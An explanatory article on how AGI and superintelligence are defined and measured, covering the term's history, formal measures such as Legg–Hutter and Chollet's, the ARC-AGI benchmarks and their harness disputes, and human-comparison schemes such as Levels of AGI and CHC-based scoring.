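# What "AGI" and "superintelligence" mean, and whether reaching them would solve everything else

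## Where do the terms come from, and what would a precise definition have to do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to an AI system with broad abilities that, by most definitions, at least match a person's. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) refers to a system far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Leading AI companies say AGI is their goal, and forecasters predict when it will arrive, but researchers have no shared definition of either term and no shared test for AGI. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that when Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, he named neither a definition nor a test.

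### How the name arose

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, but the earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. The paper, written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, discusses the arms race that new manufacturing methods and advanced AI might set off. It defines AGI as systems that equal or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could take a person's place in almost any phase of industrial or military work. The systems do not have to be conscious or resemble the brain. This early definition already combines three tests (hardware, reasoning and the jobs taken over), and a machine could pass one and fail another.

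Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who did most to spread the term, learned of Gubrud's paper only years later. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel (2011) describes how the phrase came up a second time. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, he popularised the term in 2007.

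The inventor Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing. Goertzel disliked the term because it implied that other AI was "weak", which seemed a poor label for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it had a mind really has one. "General intelligence" recalled the "g factor", the common ability that many psychologists infer because people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others.

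In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the new name as an attempt to return to the field's original goal, at a time when many researchers were training computers to master single tasks, such as Deep Blue's chess. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research in those years, remembers the name as a pejorative. It implied that some colleagues were doing serious work while others were wasting their time on games, although the work on games later helped the whole field. The name also borrowed a disputed idea from psychology. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people, because different problems require abilities that can work against each other. Goertzel had partly accepted this in 2011, when he wrote that no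 real system will ever be totally general, though some are more general than others.

The meaning of "AGI" changed as the term spread. An early formulation by Goertzel, which the essay *agi (disambiguation)* reproduces, required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control as well as the ability to learn to solve new problems. Most later definitions cover only what a system can do, and they have also dropped physical tasks. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how the definition narrowed from any task a person can do, such as making coffee or fixing a car, to any task a person can do at a computer, and then to the "economically valuable" part of those. Robots lagged behind, and people limited the definitions to what machines could plausibly achieve.

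### Generality and level of ability

In one respect the bar went up instead. Generality is the range of things a system can do, and level of ability is how well it does them. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, shows that the two are independent by comparing a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which could attempt almost any question put to them in words but did most of it badly. Generality also has degrees. *Levels of AGI*, a much-cited scheme from Google DeepMind, sorts systems only into narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a criticism of this scheme by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who would have five grades, according to how many kinds of task a system has mastered.

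Older terms distinguished between levels of machine intelligence. One scheme collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one as far above that person as the person is above a mouse. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg, makes a similar distinction. It defines AGI as roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and ASI as outperforming large groups of human experts on virtually everything. This definition of ASI excludes AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, however well it plays Go. Glossaries for the general public also separate the terms. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*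 puts AGI level with a human and ASI above even the most advanced humans.

In conversation, people have largely stopped distinguishing AGI from ASI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now speak of AGI mean what he would call ASI, while others mean something else, such as whether the machine is conscious. He thinks AGI arrived with the first models that had a command of language. Someone who uses his definition and someone who defines AGI as a machine that outclasses every expert can agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

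AGI and superintelligence are different thresholds, but there is reason to expect them to be reached close together in time, which makes it understandable that people conflate them. Today's models already surpass people at many tasks while failing at others, so by the time one is competent at all of them, it will be far better than people at many. Genewein and colleagues expect this of the first AGI. Gubrud made a related point in 1997: a machine that only reproduced human intelligence would still never tire and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. So there may never be a fully general system that is exactly at human level. Anyone writing a forecast or a contract still has to specify which threshold they mean.

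### What a usable definition has to supply

An operational definition names a measurement that anyone could use to decide whether a term applies. "Drunk" has no such definition in ordinary speech, but traffic law supplies one by setting a blood alcohol limit. Alan Turing did the same for machines in 1950, when he replaced the question of whether they can think with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a definition nobody can measure is hardly a definition, and criticizes well-known accounts of AGI as inconsistent, unachievable or impossible to assess.

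The gaps become visible in notation. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, replaces the statement "A is an AGI" with

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

which reads: system A is an AGI relative to a family of tasks T, a weighting μ of those tasks, a measure of performance Π, and a budget B of computing power, memory, practice, time and tools. If any of the four is missing, Majumdar regards the claim as undefined rather than false, much as "Anna is taller than" is neither true nor false.

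The choice and weighting of tasks alone can determine whether a system counts as AGI. Suppose a system scores 1.0 on programming problems and 0.2 on running a small office for several months. Its average is 0.84 if programming carries four fifths of the weight, but 0.36 if running the office does. Further testing cannot show which weighting is right, because that depends on what the label is for. As Scientific American notes, *Levels of AGI* specifies neither the tasks nor how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one.

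Majumdar goes further and offers a proof that an arbitrarily small change in the weighting can make a system lose the label, if weight moves onto tasks at which the system fails. But with scores between 0 and 1, moving one percent of the weight changes an average by at most 0.01. If the label requires a minimum average score, only a system already close to that minimum can lose it through a small change. The yes-or-no label is therefore more fragile than the score, which is a good reason to publish them together.

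A definition that compares machines with people also has to specify the people. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds three unstated choices in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. A human standard also rises over time unless the definition fixes a date, because people with better tools and schooling can do more. Genewein and colleagues address this by limiting the experts in their definition of ASI to the technology of 2010. Otherwise the experts could in principle build a superintelligence first and use it to match the machine.

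Reliability and the way results are combined belong together. Majumdar gives two formulas for an overall score. The first is the weighted average:

G(A) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with tasks τ drawn according to μ

The second fixes a tolerated share of failures δ and asks for the highest score that the system reaches on at least 1 − δ of the tasks. The two can rank systems in opposite orders. If system X scores 0.9 on nine tasks in ten and zero on the tenth, while system Y scores 0.7 on all of them, X has the higher average, 0.81 to 0.70. Under the second measure, with δ at 5%, X scores zero and Y scores 0.70. A research group looking for good ideas might prefer X, while an employer who wants to leave the system unsupervised for a month would choose Y. This is a practical problem. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which adds up scores on a battery of cognitive abilities, warns that a system could total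 90% while scoring zero on long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia.

Tools and cost change results just as much. When OpenAI's o3 model made its large advance on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, each task cost about $30 in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one, according to Science News. A person solves such puzzles for far less. More recently, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Huang's announcement, scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, depending on the harness (the software around a model during a test). According to the AGI Society, the higher score came with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Either score may be the right one to quote, if the definition fixed the harness beforehand.

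Finally, someone has to apply the definition, and someone may later want to change it. Aguilera Briones wants every proposed definition to come with a record of who wrote it, who gains from a given verdict, who certifies the result, which outsiders can check it and who may revise the wording. A company that profits when its product counts as AGI may still write a good definition, but outsiders would treat it like a safety standard drafted by the firm it regulates.

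Few people who use the term need a definition that meets all these requirements. A novelist needs none of them, and a researcher naming a long-term direction needs only a few. All of them are necessary when money, legal duties or a recorded forecast depends on whether a system meets the definition.

### Vague or ambiguous?

Philosophers call a word vague when it has no sharp boundary. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, or how many grains must be removed before a heap is no longer a heap. Vague words are still useful because people agree on what to count and on the clear cases at either end, and when a rule needs a line, someone can draw one that is arbitrary but workable. An ambiguous word, by contrast, has several meanings. "Bank" can mean the side of a river or a place that lends money, and the speaker has to say which is meant, because drawing a line more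 carefully does not help.

"AGI" is a vague term, but some arguments can legitimately use it without a precise definition. Genewein and colleagues don't set exact thresholds because they treat intelligence as a continuum, and their argument requires only a wide gap between AGI and ASI.

The ambiguity is a bigger problem. Aguilera Briones argues that three prominent proposals measure three different quantities. One grades performance and breadth, another compares a profile of cognitive abilities with that of a well-educated adult, and the third measures how efficiently a system learns new skills. To test whether this matters, Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition. The claim met the performance-based definitions but did not meet three other families.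 The result for the economic family was undecided because evidence that the systems were replacing labour was lacking. A single author chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise doesn't show how the newest models would fare. It does show that the verdict on one claim about one generation of systems can depend on which of the definitions in current use is applied. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI exists or is near to speakers who switch between such definitions without saying so.

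A defender of the term could fairly reply that its definitions disagree only about systems of intermediate ability. A calculator meets none of them, and a machine that learned any job faster than a person and did it better would meet them all, so the ambiguity might disappear as systems improve. How long that takes depends on how uneven the systems' abilities are. A model that scores high on one scale and low on another can meet some definitions but not others for years, while people make announcements and sign contracts that use the term.

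Uncertainty about what the word means also makes it harder to judge whether building AGI or ASI would solve the other large problems. The endpoint claim is that once such a system exists, it will solve them itself or their solutions will follow as a matter of course.

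## Can general intelligence be defined by a formula or by how fast a system learns?

An equation would remove more of the ambiguity in "general intelligence" than any verbal definition. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed one in *Universal Intelligence*. Shane Legg had suggested the name AGI a few years earlier, and Marcus Hutter had developed the theory of an ideal learning machine called AIXI. They drew on a range of experts' definitions of human intelligence and summarized what these had in common as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also wanted an absolute scale, because an IQ score only ranks a person against other people, which would be of little use for machines whose performance can differ by many orders of magnitude.

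### The Legg–Hutter measure

In this framework an agent and an environment interact in cycles. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. A game of chess is an environment, and so is a maze or a series of numbers to predict. The agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its score. E contains every environment that a computer program can describe, including those that involve chance, provided the rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, so each additional bit of complexity halves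 the weight. (Majumdar used μ for the weighting of tasks; here it is a single environment.)

Nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments, so the measure has to favour some of them. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Anyone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 applies this principle. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

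The resulting order agrees with common sense in clear cases. Deep Blue earns a high reward at chess but fails nearly everywhere else, and chess carries little weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards, and repeats the best action nine times out of ten. The basic learner scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment.

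Suppose that only two environments existed, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 0.125 and 0.03125. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while agent B earns 0.2 and 1.0:

Υ(A) = 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.1 ≈ 0.116

Υ(B) = 0.125 × 0.2 + 0.03125 × 1.0 ≈ 0.056

A comes out about twice as intelligent as B, although B collects more reward in total.

Nobody can do this sum exactly for real environments, because no procedure computes K. Finding the shortest program for an environment would require running all the shorter programs to see what they produce. Some of them never stop, and no general method can identify which. Finding a 500-bit program shows that K is at most 500, but it is usually impossible to rule out a shorter one. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore worked on an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and they acknowledged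 that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The formula also supplies only three of the four things Majumdar requires, which are the tasks, their weights and a measure of performance. It sets no budget, so an agent may use any amount of computing power.

### Which machine measures the complexity?

Measurements are often approximate, and that need not invalidate a definition. A harder problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. K is relative to a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter reply that any such machine can simulate another, so changing machines lengthens the shortest program by at most the length of the simulator, which is a small constant for reasonable machines.

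A constant of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a string of a million bits. But the measure gives most of its weight to the simplest environments, where the constant can be larger than the complexity itself, and the constant also appears in an exponent. In the example above, another machine might swap the two complexities, so that the first environment has a complexity of 5 bits and the second 3, a change of only two bits each. A then scores about 0.041 and B about 0.131, which makes B more intelligent by a factor of about three.

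Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that such reversals have almost no limit. They studied AIXI, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward when it weights possible environments by their simplicity. AIXI gets the top Legg–Hutter score if the agent and the measure use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter constructed a machine that makes one environment very simple, in which everything proceeds normally as long as the agent follows a certain policy, such as doing nothing, but every reward is zero forever after the first deviation. An AIXI built on this machine sticks to the policy unless it already expects almost no reward from it. Because it never deviates, it never collects evidence that the penalty isn't real.

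An AIXI built on a badly chosen reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the scale is based on an ordinary machine. Conversely, any policy that a computer can carry out can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter point out that this includes doing nothing. In a bit-prediction task where random guessing gets half the bits right, AIXI with a badly chosen machine can get only a third right.

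The obvious defence is that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but they had no definition of a natural one. The physicist Markus Müller had tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. One could require that the machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. The bad machines are also not especially different from ordinary ones. If AIXI may abandon the prescribed policy only once its expected reward falls below 1%, Leike and Hutter's bound implies that the bad machine can run any program of the ordinary machine with seven extra bits.

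The trouble arises when a system has to act. If it only predicts, changing the machine adds at most a bounded number of errors, which is one attraction of judging language models by perplexity, the usual measure of how badly they predict text. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that no such guarantee can exist for AIXI.

Choosing the machine therefore means choosing the weights of the tasks, which the formula seemed to have settled. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A practical reason to share that doubt is that a hospital or a law firm would take an enormously long program to describe, so the formula gives almost no weight to the places where people would want to employ an AGI. Legg and Hutter could answer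 that an agent that learns well in simple worlds will probably learn well in complicated ones too. That may be true, but it is a hypothesis about agents that the formula can't establish. The measure works better as a theoretical ideal, and Leike and Hutter allow that AIXI may still serve as one.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Chollet argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. His measure therefore accounts for the scope of tasks, how much each task differs from what the system has already encountered ("generalization difficulty"), the knowledge the system started with, and the experience it needed.

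Two people who pass the same driving test have the same skill. If one needed ten lessons and the other eighty, the first learned more efficiently, unless she had already driven tractors on a farm. The Legg–Hutter measure gives an agent full credit for reward it earns through built-in knowledge, whereas Chollet counts that knowledge against the agent.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, praises the definition but questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning. The safer claim, which the dialogue presents as hard to dispute, is that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. The formal version of the definition also relies on algorithmic information theory, the study of program length, so its exact values can't be computed, for the same reason that K can't. Chollet's proposal became influential largely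 because he published a test with it.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

An ARC-AGI-1 task usually shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by moving every shape down as if by gravity. The test-taker must apply the rule to a new grid. The rule changes from task to task, so memorised answers are much less useful.

Scores rose slowly for several years. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the winner of the 2020 competition solved 20% of the private tasks. In early 2024 the best systems were still at about 34%, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. The best entry in the 2024 competition reached 55.5%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% by July 2026.

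ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the tasks harder to solve by using large amounts of computing power. In May 2025 the best system scored 3.0%. By December the winning competition entry had reached 24% for $0.20 per task, according to ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the series. At that time, the best commercial model scored 37.6%, and a system that repeatedly refined a model's answers scored 54%. Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026.

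It is unclear whether these systems became better learners in general or only better at coloured grids. Aguilera Briones warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a model with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data alone, solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Training and testing took a little over four hours on a single chip. The model can do nothing else of note, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 evidently doesn't require general intelligence. It scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that the redesign did make specialised shortcuts harder, at least for a while.

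### ARC-AGI-3

The third test, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the grids with interactive games. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the first two versions tested static reasoning, while the third also requires exploration, planning, memory and the discovery of goals. Players get no instructions and must work out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. The games rely only on "core knowledge", elementary notions that every player can be expected to have, because the designers are trying to equalise the prior knowledge that Chollet's definition subtracts.

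The scoring follows the definition as well. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists several resources that a learner might use up, including data, time, computing power and risk, and makes what it calls an "opinionated" decision to reduce them to one: the number of actions needed to solve an unfamiliar game. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is

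(human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%; if it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight. A low total can come from inefficient solutions as well as unsolved games, so it is not the share of games that a model completed.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score was 0.37%, which a revision of the paper soon changed to 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the commentator Alberto compared this with GPT-5.5's 0.43% three months earlier and noted that models would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

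ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Within these games, Astra met the efficiency half of that definition by ARC Prize's chosen measure. At its maximum reasoning effort and on the more favourable harness, it used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The median covers only players who completed the level. At launch, The Decoder had described a stricter baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, but said in September that this was wrong for frontier models, which generally use about as few actions as a person once they understand a game.

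Astra performed "as efficiently as a human" when measured by actions, but not by cost. That run cost $17,332, which would be about $128 a game even if it had covered all 135 games in the benchmark. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

The count of actions also starts when the game does, so it leaves out everything a model learned before. This is a serious gap, because Chollet's definition has to account for prior experience, and outsiders don't know what a company's training data contained. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder reports that on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with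 training on similar puzzles, though his test can't identify what Anthropic trained the model on.

### One model, two scores

The harnesses differ mainly in what the model retains between moves. In the standard harness, it carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness, the source of the 99.9%, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its own models. ARC Prize ran Astra on both at six levels of reasoning effort:

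| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights that Astra did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without it at maximum effort. The better scores also cost less. So in the standard harness, Astra was probably held back in large part by losing its own earlier reasoning, and much less by an inability to work out the games.

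ARC Prize justifies the standard harness by saying that all companies' models face the same interface and that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. But the human testers kept their train of thought between moves, and in that respect the adapter is closer to the conditions they played under. The standard harness score is better for comparing models, and the adapter score is better for estimating what a customer would get from OpenAI's product. The widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which TNW admits it also printed, is misleading because it combines a score from the adapter with one from the standard harness.

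OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol improved when it could keep its reasoning and compact its context. Chollet responded in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* by accepting general settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for the test, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. He still excluded harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

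His own definition explains the distinction. A harness written for a particular game contains its author's knowledge of that game, so the score partly measures what the author knows. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. General-purpose memory adds no such knowledge. Other cases are harder to classify. Strands Agents, which offers a software kit for building AI agents, says that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it write and run code, and it built its own maze solvers and planners. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

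In a definition of AGI, "the system" can mean the model alone, the model with its memory, or the model with memory and tools. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists results with the name of the harness.

### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

Semafor's early report, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, presented ARC-AGI-3 as an alarm for AGI, although the claim it reports from Chollet was more modest, that rapid improvement would represent real progress. ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch that saturation would not prove AGI, and in September it declined to call Astra an AGI. If a system can't solve a game that ordinary people can, it lacks a skill that people can acquire, and so falls short of ARC Prize's definition. Solving every game would show only that the system has closed this particular gap, because the games have fixed rules,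 definite goals and a narrow format, and much of what people do has none of these.

ARC Prize looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", and designs a new set whenever AI masters the last one. A test can measure something real before AI masters it, even if a critic might call replacing it moving the goalposts. The first version exposed a weakness that a 10,000-fold increase in scale had not removed. On the third, Astra wrote itself compact notes on the objects, rules and planned moves of games it had never seen, and ARC Prize regards the result as meaningful progress towards generalization. The evidence from Witness is a reason for caution about how much of the recent progress carries over to other games, but it doesn't show that there was no progress.

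ARC Prize had not chosen a successor in September. It was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger already use the name "ARC-AGI-4" for a test of open-ended innovation. Such a test will be harder to score, since nobody can know in advance how many actions a new idea should take. And if each test measures only the remaining gap between people and machines, AGI arrives when nobody can find another task that people learn easily and machines don't. No single score can establish that, because the test designers may only have run out of ideas.

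## Can it be defined by comparison with people?

People are the only agreed example of general intelligence, so most definitions of AGI compare systems with them. A system qualifies if it can do what people can do, about as well as they do it. This approach needs no theory of ideal agents. Researchers have published three detailed versions of it, two of them from Google DeepMind.

### Levels of AGI

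In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed the scheme usually called "Levels of AGI". They reviewed nine earlier definitions and concluded that a good one should concern what a system can do, not what goes on inside it. A machine therefore doesn't need to be conscious to count as an AGI. It also doesn't need to have a body or to have been deployed, but it must be able to learn new skills and ask for help when needed. Morris and colleagues also preferred a series of levels to a single threshold, like the levels of automation used to grade self-driving cars.

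Each system gets a grade for performance and is either narrow or general:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | None |
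| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be ASI) |

An evaluator grades a general system by comparing it on each task with adults who have the relevant skill, then finding the level it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues judged that the language models of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated the models "Emerging AGI" overall.

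The comparison with skilled adults makes the standard higher than it looks. A system's written English is compared only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English, so the comparison group changes with every task. Hardly anyone could match the median tax lawyer, radiologist and translator of Finnish. If the list of tasks includes these specialities, a "Competent AGI" would have a wider range of skills than any person. Morris and colleagues nevertheless consider this level the best match for many existing definitions of AGI, though they put OpenAI's definition, which concerns economically valuable work, two levels higher.

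Morris and colleagues deliberately left out the list of tasks and the pass mark. They expected the pass mark to be very high but below 100%, because generally intelligent people also fail at some things. They imagined a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks. A system would fall short of a level if testers could find things that people typically can do and the system can't. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but two evaluators who follow it honestly could give the same model different grades.

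### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and more than thirty co-authors, supplies the missing list of abilities. It defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult, and takes the list from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many different tests and using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of scores that rise and fall together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow it.

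Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten broad abilities worth ten points each, and count a total of 100% as AGI. They divide each ability's points among narrower ones. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for induction, two for understanding what other people know or believe, and one each for planning and adapting to feedback. One question about other people's knowledge describes a can of crisps with mould inside and asks whether a shopper who picks it up is likely to know about the mould. An evaluator sets tasks for each narrower ability and adds up the points. The paper's questions are only illustrations, so evaluators can use the best tests available at the time, although they may then disagree about the marks.

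The published results cover two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
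| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. In the memory tests, a system has to recall an address mentioned earlier in the day, or the main conflict in a film from last weekend. Developers can partly make up for the weakness with a very long context window, which lets a model take in more material at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", because a strength in one ability hides a gap in another. They argue that the workaround is expensive and won't work for tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

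In August 2026, the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed only these two models, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The definition treats ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of on-the-spot reasoning. Models have improved enormously at these puzzles since GPT-5, so a current model would probably score higher on at least that ability.

### Can a high score make up for a zero?

Suppose system A scores 57% in all ten abilities, while system B scores 63.3% in nine of them and zero in the tenth. Their arithmetic means are the same:

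A: (10 × 57) ÷ 10 = 57

B: (9 × 63.3 + 0) ÷ 10 = 57

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. It gives A 57% and B zero, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. The minimum, or lowest score, gives the same results. Which system is better depends on the job, as with Majumdar's two formulas.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the arithmetic mean because it allows excellence in one ability to compensate for failure in another, whereas general intelligence, in Fourati's view, requires adequate competence in every essential ability. Fourati uses a formula that can be made more or less forgiving:

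M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. With p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches zero it approaches the geometric mean. With p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is harsher still, and as p falls further the result approaches the minimum. Fourati doesn't choose a single value of p, but averages M(p) over the whole range from −1 to 1. On this measure system A keeps its 57% and system B drops to about 24%. GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (The current version of *A Definition of AGI* has 57% for GPT-5.)

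The stricter formulas also have a problem, because they depend heavily on whether a score is exactly zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1% in memory storage instead of zero, no user would have noticed the difference, but its geometric mean would have jumped from zero to 39%. Fourati avoids the collapse by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. A number a thousand times smaller would have produced 8%. The average over the whole range of formulas is much less sensitive to this, since most of its value comes from the less strict ones.

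Fourati also points out that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, roughly 10% to 18% depending on the version, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because ARC-AGI-2 scores are on an unrelated scale and, even with a similar comparison for GPT-4, there are only two examples.

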